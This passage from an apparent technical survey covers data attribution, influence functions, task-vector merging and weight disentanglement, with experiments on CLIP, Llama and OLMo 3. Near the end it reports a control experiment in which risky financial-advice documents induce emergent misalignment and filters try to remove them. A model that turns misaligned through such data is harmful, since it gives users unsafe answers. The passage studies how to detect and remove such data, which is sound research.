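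In practice, developers train on small batches, usually with optimizers such as AdamW, so the exact result does not apply. The evidence that the approximation is still useful comes from image models. Across seven datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models after one epoch (one pass through the data) worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. Gradients from the first five epochs also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 to the first epoch's gradient. Ilharco and colleagues had also found that merged accuracy levelled off after a few hundred steps. Crisostomi, one of Zhou's co-authors, argues in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026) that task vectors inherit a structure from gradients, which tend to change each layer mainly along a few directions. A merging method can use this structure to reduce interference.

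### The linear regime

Similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, so a further step is needed to get from weights to outputs. One explanation for the success of task arithmetic is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model behaves like its tangent at the starting point:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}\,\tau$$

Here Δf(x) is the change in the output for an input x, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of that output at the starting weights. If this held exactly, the effects of τ<sub>A</sub> and τ<sub>B</sub> on every output would add. For a task vector from a single gradient step on n examples, the effect would be a sum over those examples, −(η/n)∑∇f<sup>⊤</sup>∇ℓ<sub>j</sub>. This sum is close to the influence-function formula without the inverse Hessian, so the same assumption would support both attribution and merging.

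Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP. They took ordinary task vectors and inserted them into the tangent approximation. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, accuracy would have barely changed. Instead, it fell substantially on single tasks for models of every size, and it also fell after merging. They then fine-tuned the tangent model itself, which recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy. These are the results for the smallest model, which had an accuracy of 48.4% before any fine-tuning:

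| Task vectors and model | Accuracy after adding eight | Normalised accuracy | Target accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors, ordinary model | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary vectors, tangent model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Vectors trained in the tangent model | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

The first two rows show that merging in an ordinary model relies partly on its nonlinear behaviour, but the third shows that forcing the model to be linear makes merging and subtraction work better.

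Language models can also leave the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights, and proved bounds on how far the fine-tuned model can then drift from its linear approximation. The proofs assume squared loss and plain gradient descent. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a moderate penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by 87%, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. But the gap between the model's outputs and those of the linear approximation fell by just 17%, and weaker penalties made the gap larger. Keeping the weights close to their starting values therefore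 doesn't reliably keep the model linear.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a different condition. Let D<sub>t</sub> be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that these sets do not overlap. A model has weight disentanglement for a set of task vectors if its outputs can be written as

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t) + g_0(x)$$

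where g<sub>t</sub> is zero for inputs outside D<sub>t</sub>, and g<sub>0</sub> is zero for inputs inside any of the tasks. On pictures of traffic signs, the merged model then gives the same outputs as if only the traffic-sign vector had been added. On inputs that belong to no task, it gives the outputs of the original model.

Disentanglement is possible without linearity because the functions g<sub>t</sub> can be curved. Even with linearity, the digit vector could still shift the outputs for traffic signs, which would violate disentanglement. Both conditions make the interaction c<sub>12</sub> zero on the model's outputs, but only disentanglement also makes the unwanted effects zero.

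To measure departures from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare predicted labels ŷ with and without the other task's vector:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} P_{x \sim D_t}\big[\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) \neq \hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big]$$

For CLIP, this error was low near the starting weights and rose when both scaling factors exceeded 1. Part of this pattern is automatic, since ξ is zero for any network when both factors are zero. The tangent models had a larger region of low error, which is more informative. This accounts for the second row of the table, where the merged tangent model stayed closer to its own specialists but was less accurate because those specialists were weak. Linearity thus helps disentanglement but isn't necessary for it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) repeats this conclusion.

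Pre-training seems to matter more. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model reached 48.5% on single tasks, but the merged model got 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one. Tangent models started from random weights did no better, with 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after merging. Their outputs add exactly by construction, so interactions cannot explain the failure. Instead, each vector changed the outputs on every other task.

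### Training updates to stay separate

Ordinary fine-tuning produces task vectors that are far from disentangled when added at full strength. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) added all eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model with α = 1. Accuracy was 32.0%, below the model's 48.4% before fine-tuning. Tuning α raised it to 73.5%, compared with 90.9% for the specialists.

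Their remedy, TAK, changes how each task vector is trained. In a tangent model, adding ατ<sub>B</sub> shifts the outputs for an input x by αJ(x)τ<sub>B</sub>, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Averaged over A's inputs, the squared shift is

$$\alpha^2\, \tau_B^{\top} G_A\, \tau_B, \qquad G_A = \text{average of } J(x)^{\top}J(x) \text{ over } D_A$$

TAK adds a version of this quantity to the loss while training on B. Whoever holds dataset A can compute G<sub>A</sub> once and share it without sharing the data. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with products of two small matrices. This approximation is closely related to the EK-FAC method for influence functions. Computing it needed only 128 examples per task and took four minutes for all eight tasks.

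With TAK and no tuning of α, the merged tangent model reached 85.8%. Subtracting a TAK task vector lowered accuracy on the target task to 3.4%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller for T5-base, a language model fine-tuned on six tasks that mostly test whether one sentence follows from another. TAK reached 78.7% on these tasks, compared with 75.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.3% for a method that uses the other tasks' data. TAK protects only tasks whose matrices are available during training, so it cannot repair existing task vectors.

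Another option is to restrict which weights may change. The method in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) updates only weights whose values have little effect on the model's outputs across tasks. In Porrello and colleagues' comparison, it reached 79.7% accuracy on the smallest CLIP model. Fine-tuning only the attention layers, which move information between parts of the input, reached 78.2%, but this result depended heavily on tuning α, and accuracy was 22.5% with α = 1.

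Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, try to explain where disentanglement comes from. They prove that it holds in a tangent model if different tasks rely on separate internal features, each corresponding to a column of a weight matrix. Under their assumptions, the columns used by different tasks are also at right angles, and the columns in CLIP nearly are. This is weak evidence, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues treat the angles as a clue to disentanglement rather than its cause.

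Real tasks often share features, so their method, OrthoReg, acts on the updates. For the change ΔW in each weight matrix, it adds the penalty

$$\lVert \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W - I \rVert_F^2$$

which is smallest when the columns of ΔW are at right angles and have length 1. This also made the task vectors of different tasks more nearly orthogonal. With ordinary fine-tuning of the largest CLIP model, merged accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.2% and normalised accuracy from 89.2% to 100.1%.

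OrthoReg improves the merged model, but much of the increase in normalised accuracy comes from comparing that model with less accurate specialists. Dividing the merged accuracy by the normalised accuracy implies that the specialists' average accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%, and from about 91% to 78% for the smallest model. Liu and colleagues read a normalised accuracy of 100% as a near-total absence of interference, but it also reflects this decline.

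### Models without written labels

CLIP might be unusually easy to edit because it learned from a large and varied set of captioned pictures. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) studied image models that do not learn from text and can only choose from a fixed list of classes. Because such a model needs a new output layer for each task, they first trained that layer with the rest of the network frozen, then froze it and fine-tuned the rest. To merge the models, they added the task vectors to the shared network and attached each task's output layer.

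All the models showed some disentanglement near their starting weights. It was weaker in MAE and DINO, two models trained on unlabelled images, and strongest in CLIP, included for comparison. Disentanglement therefore does not depend on training with captions, although larger pre-training datasets and larger models seem to strengthen it.

The practical benefit was small. A model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, averaged 80.7% accuracy with new output layers alone and 81.7% after adding the task vectors. MAE improved from 62.8% to 63.1%. For DINO the best scaling factor was zero, so the merged model was the original network with new output layers. The other models used factors of 0.05 to 0.15. Edits this small are unlikely to interfere much, but they transfer little of what the models learned in fine-tuning. Even for CLIP, the gain over new output layers alone was only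 2 to 4 points.

### What merged accuracy leaves unmeasured

These experiments support the limited claim that updates from the same pre-trained model, suitably scaled, keep much of their effect on their own tasks when added together. Normalised accuracy does not show how nearly additive the effects are, because it compares a merged model at a reduced α with specialists at full strength. A low score could reflect either interference or the weakening of each update. The error ξ avoids this problem by using the same α in both models, but it counts only changes in the predicted label, so a vector could make the model much less confident on another task without changing ξ.

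The definition of disentanglement also fits alignment poorly, because it requires tasks with separate inputs, as traffic signs and handwritten digits roughly are. Honesty, politeness and willingness to refuse can all affect the answer to a single question, so there is no separate set of inputs that an update for one of them should leave unaffected. The relevant standard for such behaviours is whether the effects of their updates add up on the same inputs, which accuracy on eight separate image tasks does not test.

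Subtraction has a similar problem, since it is judged successful if the target behaviour falls while a control score holds up. In the GPT-2 experiment, the control was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which would probably not reveal a change in how the model answers medical questions or responds to threats. Whether merged language models keep their safety training has to be tested separately.

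## The case that interactions are real but can be modelled

Influence scores and task vectors add up because both come from first-order approximations, which drop every term that involves two pieces of data at once. Some researchers therefore treat additivity as a convenient approximation and try to recover the missing terms, either by calculating them from a single trained model or by fitting a richer formula to the results of many training runs.

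### A pairwise term for influence functions

Heo and colleagues keep the influence function's linear estimate of how the weights respond to losing some examples, but improve its linear estimate of how the output responds to the weights. Let u<sub>j</sub> = H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the estimated shift in the weights when we remove example j. Removing a group G then shifts the weights by δ, the sum of its members' u<sub>j</sub>. Expanding the output f to second order gives

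$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta$$

where H<sub>f</sub> is the Hessian of the output, not of the training loss. Writing δ as a sum turns this into

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_{j \in G} \nabla f^{\top}u_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k \in G} \kappa(j,k), \qquad \kappa(a,b) = u_a^{\top} H_f\, u_b$$

The first sum is the ordinary influence score of the group. In the second, each pair of different examples appears twice, which cancels the ½, so κ(a,b) estimates the interaction c<sub>12</sub>. The terms κ(a,a) correct the scores of single examples. Adding a group instead of removing it reverses δ, which changes the sign of the first sum but not of the second.

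In the toy model from the discussion of influence functions, the new term removes most of the error when the output is θ². The first-order prediction for removing 20 of the 100 examples was −0.064, and the true change was −0.04. Each u<sub>j</sub> is −0.008 and H<sub>f</sub> is 2, so the new term adds 0.0256 and the prediction becomes −0.0384. If the output is θ itself, H<sub>f</sub> is zero, so the new term is also zero and the prediction stays at −0.16, while the true change is −0.20.

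### Duplicates and labels

When f is a loss, a positive κ means that two examples are redundant: together they lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each of ten near-duplicate examples lowers the loss on a test question by 0.02 to first order, and κ is 0.002 for every pair of them, including each example paired with itself. The ten examples form 100 ordered pairs, so the second sum adds ½ × 100 × 0.002 = 0.10 to the loss. If the ten examples were unrelated, only the ten self-pairs would contribute, adding 0.01.

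| Change | Sum of scores | Ten near-duplicates | Ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all ten | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Removing all ten | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.21 |

Summing the scores doubles the apparent benefit of adding the duplicates and understates the damage from removing them by a third. By this formula, the tenth copy lowers the loss by only 0.001, adding 20 copies has no net effect, and adding 30 raises the loss. A quadratic always reverses direction at some point, even if the real effect doesn't, so the estimate is only trustworthy for moderate changes.

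Labels matter because they set the direction in which an example pushes the model. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on an example is (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is the input, y<sub>i</sub> is the label (0 or 1) and p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability of a 1. Substituting this into κ gives

$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b)\; x_a^{\top} M\, x_b, \qquad M = H^{-1}H_f H^{-1}$$

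Suppose a filter gives two similar emails a 60% chance of being spam. If both are spam, the first two factors are both −0.4, their product is 0.16, and the emails are redundant. If one is legitimate, its factor is +0.6, the product is −0.24, and the emails are complementary. An email that the filter already classifies correctly with 99% confidence has a factor of magnitude 0.01, so it barely interacts with other emails.

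Heo and colleagues extend the result to deep classifiers by replacing x<sub>i</sub> with the gradient of the network's logits. For the simple rule about labels to hold, the output must also curve upwards in the relevant directions. Where a network's loss curves downwards, examples that push the weights the same way can reinforce each other.

### Correcting the weights instead

Basu, You and Feizi had already proposed a second-order correction for groups in 2020. Heo and colleagues say that it expands the retrained weights to second order and leaves the output linear, while their own method does the reverse. In the toy model with θ as the output, expanding the weights this way improves the prediction from −0.16 to −0.192, close to the true value of −0.20.

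Basu and colleagues reported that their estimates got worse on non-linear models. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training loss. In a neural network, the minimum that training finds may not move smoothly as an example's importance changes, so a second derivative of that movement is unreliable. But the loss on held-out data is a smooth function of the weights.

Including more of the second-order terms can also make a prediction worse, even when everything is smooth. In the toy model with θ² as the output, correcting only the weights moves the prediction from −0.064 to −0.077, further from the true −0.04. Applying both corrections gives −0.051, which is still worse than correcting only the output. This happens because the two omitted terms have opposite signs here.

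### Tests of the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and architecture, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they built 50 groups of training examples. Each group usually contained a random example and the 399 others for which the model's outputs were most similar. They retrained the model without each group and compared the actual change in average held-out loss with the change the formula predicted.

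The pairwise term gave the highest rank correlation in all six settings. Summed scores alone correlated strongly on the digits but hardly at all in the harder settings, and the pairwise term raised the correlation by up to 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction as well either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

This success is slightly surprising because Koh and colleagues had traced most of the error for their simple classifiers to the training Hessian, which the new formula does not update. The formula may work here because the output is the average held-out loss. Training brings the weights close to a minimum of that loss, where the slope is small and curvature accounts for much of any change. The slope is usually larger for a single test question, so the pairwise term might help less there.

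Heo and colleagues then used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of the pool one example at a time, penalising each candidate for its overlap with those already chosen. This method scored best on five tasks and beat random selection on all seven. It averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores.

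The largest contrast was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave 19% accuracy, compared with 47% for random data. Adding the pairwise term raised accuracy to 53%, but two methods that chose text resembling the target task reached 58%. Calculating the pairwise term took about 50 seconds per task, on top of about 31 GPU-hours that the individual scores also need.

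These results show that ignoring redundancy can be worse than having no scores. They are weaker evidence that the estimated interactions are accurate, because none of the rival methods in the Llama test explicitly rewarded variety, and a cruder penalty for similar examples might have produced much of the same gain.

### Scoring a group by the information it supplies

A group's score can also be defined to account for redundancy. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a group by how much removing it raises uncertainty about the model's output on a query. It computes this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which examples with similar gradients carry information about each other. For a single output, the score is ½ ln(variance without the group / variance with it).

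Suppose the variance is 1 with no data, and each copy of a relevant example acts as a measurement with a noise variance of 1. With n copies, the variance is 1/(1 + n). If the training data contain ten copies, removing one raises the uncertainty by ½ ln(11/10), or 0.048, so the ten separate scores sum to 0.48. Removing all ten raises it by ½ ln 11, or 1.20. This group score accounts for the redundancy without a pairwise correction.

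Searching for the best group under this definition takes a lot of computation, so the method instead scores each group by how much uncertainty training on that group alone removes. The two scores provably agree when the noise is very large, but the leading term they share is a sum over single examples, so the agreement holds in the limit where interactions disappear. At moderate noise, the practical search still accounts for redundancy because it recalculates each candidate's value after every choice.

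In this approximation, uncertainty does not depend on the labels. Two similar examples with opposite labels therefore count as redundant, although they are complementary under Heo and colleagues' formula. The score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish examples that encourage a behaviour from those that discourage it. Anyone tracing a harmful behaviour would need another method to tell them apart.

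### When linear fits and influence functions agree

A calculation from one trained model can miss effects that appear only when the data change a lot. The alternative is to observe the results for many selections of data, as with a linear datamodel, but fit a more flexible formula to them. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) do this for whole training tasks in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. They first ask when the linear version gives the same answer as an influence function.

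Suppose that v contains only single-group and pairwise terms, and that each random selection includes a group with probability p. The coefficient that a linear fit gives to group i, and the slope of v at the full dataset, are

$$\beta_i = c_i + p\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{slope}_i = c_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$$

The factor p appears because each of the other groups is present in only a fraction p of the random selections. For two groups that supply the same fact, v = z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, so each group has a slope of 0 and, with p = ½, a linear coefficient of 0.5. The two methods agree if the interactions are zero.

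Zhang and colleagues prove a general version with bounds on the remaining error. They also tested it on a binary classifier where the effects were nearly linear. Both methods correlated at 0.97 or higher with the results of removing one example and retraining, and at 0.96 with each other.

### Kernel surrogates

To capture interactions, Zhang and colleagues replace the linear formula with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the outcome for a selection S from the outcomes for similar selections:

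$$\hat v(S) = \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma D(S,S_i)}$$

Here S<sub>i</sub> are the selections already observed, D is the number of tasks on which two selections differ, and regression determines the weights a<sub>i</sub>. The constant γ controls how quickly similarity falls as D grows. The formula can capture interactions among more than two tasks, and with enough observations it can fit any function of the selection. But it has no coefficients for particular tasks, so scoring a task requires averaging the predictions over many selections that include it.

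The residual error fell from 4.4 to 1.0 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and from 4.6 to 1.5 for modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on remainders. It fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for in-context learning, where the selection determines which examples go in a prompt, and from 0.2 to 0.1 for reinforcement learning on robot tasks. The linear datamodeling score improved on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Linear fit | Kernel surrogate |
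|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic formula | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment, in context | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips, in context | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight the average relative gain of about 25%. They describe it as a gain in correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but these scores measure predictions for random subsets. The addition task raises the average from about 15% to about 25%, and its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.12. The two in-context benchmarks involve no training, so they test how the contents of a prompt interact.

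In one experiment, how well the effects of training data added up depended on the training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with plain gradient descent on small batches, the curvature of its loss kept rising and the score of the linear fit fell to 0.01. The score stayed fairly constant with two training methods that favour flatter minima. The kernel surrogate remained accurate with all three methods. These results fit Ilyas and Engstrom's advice to make training smooth before relying on single-example scores.

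Kernel surrogates would normally require a training run for every selection. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by approximating the network by its tangent at the starting weights and solving a small regression for each selection. The approximation error averaged 0.4% to 2.4% of the output across four benchmarks. But this method holds the network's features fixed, so it cannot detect an interaction that arises because one task changes the features available for learning another.

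### Questions that need several facts

Pairwise terms cannot represent a question that needs three separate facts, because no pair of the facts has any effect alone. If the facts are in three groups of data, v = z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>z<sub>3</sub>. Adding terms that involve more groups soon makes the formula too large to fit. With 24 groups, there are 190,051 terms involving at most six groups.

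Heidari and colleagues keep the formula small by limiting its rank instead of the number of groups that can interact. In one version of their tensor network datamodels, the prediction is a sum of R products, with one factor for each of the d groups:

$$\hat v = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j)$$

The CP rank of v is the smallest R that reproduces v exactly. The interaction degree of v is the largest number of groups that appear together in one term of its expansion. A question that needs k facts from k different groups has interaction degree k but CP rank 1, because a single product can represent it, with the factor z<sub>j</sub> for each group the question needs and 1 for every other group. Each product takes 2d numbers, so 48 numbers are enough for 24 groups, whatever k is.

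Their theorem covers a test with m questions, each of which the model answers correctly exactly when its data include all the groups that question needs. For average accuracy on the test:

- The interaction degree equals the largest number of groups that any question needs.
- The CP rank is at most m, and equals m if no two questions need the same group.

Requiring more facts per question therefore raises the degree without raising the limit on the rank. Overlap can lower the rank. For example, z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> can be written as the single product z<sub>1</sub>(1 + z<sub>2</sub>). But a broad benchmark may contain thousands of questions that need different combinations of data, and the theorem then does not guarantee that a small formula exists. Treating answers as either fully available or fully absent is also a simplification, since models can guess or partly learn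 a fact.

### Several sources for the same fact

Real training data usually contain many sources for each fact. Suppose a question needs k facts, and that any group in the set G<sub>h</sub> can supply fact h. The model then answers correctly if it has at least one group from every set:

$$v = \prod_{h=1}^{k}\Big[1 - \prod_{j \in G_h}(1 - z_j)\Big]$$

The inner product is 1 only if every source of fact h is missing. The interaction degree is the total number of sources, so it grows with every duplicate.

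Redundancy also raises the CP rank, which doubles with each fact that has more than one source and reaches 1,024 with ten such facts. Heidari and colleagues therefore also use a tensor train, which processes the groups in a fixed order and passes a short list of numbers from each group to the next. If the sources of each fact are next to each other, two numbers are enough. One tracks whether the data so far have supplied all the earlier facts, and the other tracks whether a source for the current fact has appeared. If the sources are scattered, the list may have to track several facts at once, and its length doubles with each additional one.

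This structure also shows a weakness in the linear datamodeling score. If two facts have two sources each, then by symmetry each of the four groups has a Shapley value of ¼, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the groups could be added. The scores of any two groups therefore sum to ½. But four of the six possible pairs contain both facts and succeed, while the other two contain the same fact twice and fail. The summed scores cannot rank the pairs, even though each individual score is exactly right.

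### Tests with retrained models

For their main experiment, Heidari and colleagues built a task with this structure. A small transformer starts from a number and applies three operations in sequence, each of which adds a fixed amount modulo 31. The model learns one operation from a background dataset. The other two appear only in optional groups of training data. There are 24 optional groups, including three interchangeable ones for each of these two operations. For each of many random selections of these groups, they trained a model from scratch and recorded the log-probability of the correct final answer.

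They fitted several formulas to the same results and measured their errors on 256 other selections, where an error of 1 is what predicting the average would give:

| Formula | 256 training runs | 512 training runs | 1,024 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Sum of products | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
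| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 |

When fitted to 1,024 runs, which covered 0.006% of the possible selections, the tensor train had 89% lower error than the linear fit and 72% lower error than the kernel. More data barely improved the linear fit, as we would expect if its remaining error comes from interactions.

A harder test removed all three groups that taught one operation. The typical error in the predicted change, in units of log-probability, was 2.74 for the linear fit, 2.10 for the kernel and 1.40 for the tensor train. This kind of deletion matters to a developer who wants to remove every source of some dangerous knowledge.

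The experiment favours the new formulas in some ways. One of the two group orders tried with the tensor train came from the known structure of the task, which an analyst of real data would have to guess. But the sum of products does not depend on the order, and it did nearly as well. A third tensor formula, based on a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear fit, so the choice of structure matters.

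The gain was smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on documents about five pairings of a sport with a kind of music. Each pairing had two groups of documents, each of which could be included or left out. From 96 fine-tuning runs, the linear formula explained 57.9% of the variation in held-out outcomes (R²), and a single sum of products explained 66.8%. These are averages over 15 ways of splitting the same runs, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 8.4 percentage points, so the advantage is modest and uncertain. Averaging several fitted formulas raised R² to 73.4%. Adding interactions only between each sport and its matching music did not help (55.6%).

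On ordinary news classification, the tensor formulas had no consistent advantage. With 128 observations, they estimated individual contributions slightly better than the other fitted formulas, but simpler polynomial or kernel formulas did better across the full range of sample sizes. KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the best tensor formula.

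### Interactions that change during training

Heidari and colleagues also followed interactions over time, in models that learned to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. They divided the training expressions by number of operators, from two to five, and split each set randomly in half. This gave eight groups and 256 selections of them, and they trained on each selection with three random seeds.

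For test problems with five operators, the two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the models learned to solve them. By the end of training, they were redundant. A learning threshold probably explains the change, since one half was not enough to pass it early on, but either half was nearly enough later. An interaction measured at one point in training can therefore have the opposite sign after longer training.

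Non-additive terms accounted for up to 66% of the variation between selections during training and 22% at the end. A rank-4 approximation still captured at least 96% of what a linear formula missed, at every split of the groups that was checked. This is some of the best evidence that interactions can be large and still have a simple structure, though it comes from a small model and only eight groups.

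### The cost of finding interactions

Among these methods, those that can handle more examples can represent fewer kinds of interaction. The pairwise influence term needs no retrained models and can rank 270,000 examples, but it describes only small changes around one trained model. Tensor formulas can represent interactions among many groups, but the tests that involved retraining used at most 24 groups and needed between dozens and thousands of training runs. Kernel surrogates can replace those runs with a gradient-based estimate, but only where the tangent approximation holds.

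Heidari and colleagues tested 500 items, but these were candidate examples for a prompt, chosen four at a time, and no model was trained on them. With 800 observations for fitting, the tensor train's error was about 10% lower than the linear formula's on coin flips and 3% lower on GSM8K. The kernel did about as well as the tensor train on coin flips and better on GSM8K.

Large groups make the calculation feasible, but they hide every interaction between documents in the same group. If two documents are harmful only together and both belong to the same source, the fitted formula can identify the source but not the pair. Large groups are better suited to decisions about whole sources, such as whether to include two datasets in the same training mix.

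Even when the formula is simple, a sample cannot reveal the effect of a combination it never contains. In the 24-group task, if each run includes each group with probability ½, all three sources of a given operation are missing in one run in eight, or about 128 of 1,024 runs. If a behaviour instead needs ten particular groups together, its formula has rank 1, but on average only one of the 1,024 runs will contain all ten.

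## The case that broad behaviours have no separable causes among the examples

A formula for interactions helps a developer only if removing some manageable part of the data would change the behaviour. Some researchers doubt that this is true of a chat model's broad habits, such as its tone or political lean. A pretrained language model can already imitate many characters, or personas, including helpful assistants. On this view, fine-tuning mostly shifts the model into one of these personas, so almost any data that fit the persona would bring out all its habits, including some that appear nowhere in the data.

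### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

The most direct evidence comes from Rosser and Lee, who had expected filtering to work. They started from the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Mid-training is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which this model trains on 100 billion tokens that concentrate on mathematics, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the model on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning set with the same mix of categories. They used LoRA adapters of rank 64, which means that the change to each weight matrix can have at most 64 independent directions.

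They chose seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models: using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, a language model scored answers to 100 questions against a rubric. To find the responsible documents, Rosser and Lee tried four kinds of attribution:

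- A probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's activations, learned to separate synthetic answers that strongly showed the behaviour from answers that showed its opposite. It then scored every document.
- A language-model judge read each document and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
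- EK-FAC supplied approximate influence scores.

They removed the highest-scoring 10% of documents, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with that of removing a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%. At 10%, no method reliably beat random removal for any behaviour except refusal, and at 25% the gains were still small.

Validating feelings is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing fifty times as many documents, chosen for their supposed influence on this habit, did not make it rarer. The one apparent success, in which the probe removed the habit of citing ethical frameworks, probably came from a run that failed to produce an assistant at all. The retrained model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too.

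### A control with a known source

A filter can fail because its scores are bad, so Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove:

| How the documents were chosen | Bad documents left | Misaligned answers |
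|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.0% |
| By their true source | 0 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when the cause is a distinct set of documents, so their failure on the broad habits is more informative. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in this case, so its failure on those habits is weak evidence. EK-FAC left fewer bad documents than the activation method but twice as much misalignment. Some bad documents may do more harm than others, although differences between training runs could also explain this result.

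The control was an easier problem than the main experiment. Half of its documents were bad, they came from one recognisable source, and the filters could delete half of the data. A harder control would hide a few hundred bad documents among 25,000 and let the filters delete only 10% of the data.

### Coding problems and bold type

If a few documents caused each habit, training on unrelated documents should not produce it. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides. The resulting models used bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample, and refusals did not increase.

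Rosser and Lee found that removing the documents that ranked highest for refusal lowered the behaviour, and that adding such documents to the coding data restored it. When they added the top 25%, refusal rose above its level in the model trained on the full sample without the top 10%.

They also tried editing the training documents instead of removing them. Asterisks mark bold type in the text, so they could find and delete every bold marker. The share of answers with bold type did not fall. Attribution error cannot explain this, because the edit did not depend on attribution scores.

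### Taught and elicited behaviours

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning teaches some behaviours and elicits others by bringing out habits the mid-trained model already associates with being an assistant. The two are hard to tell apart by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, because a mid-trained model often drifts off topic. Only 14.5% of its answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 49% after their short fine-tuning and 98% for the official fine-tuned model.

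They tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. This moved every behaviour towards its fine-tuned level, sometimes all the way, but a clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings. Second, they cut off the official model's answers just before a habit appeared and let both models continue. The mid-trained model now showed most of the habits too, except refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught these two.

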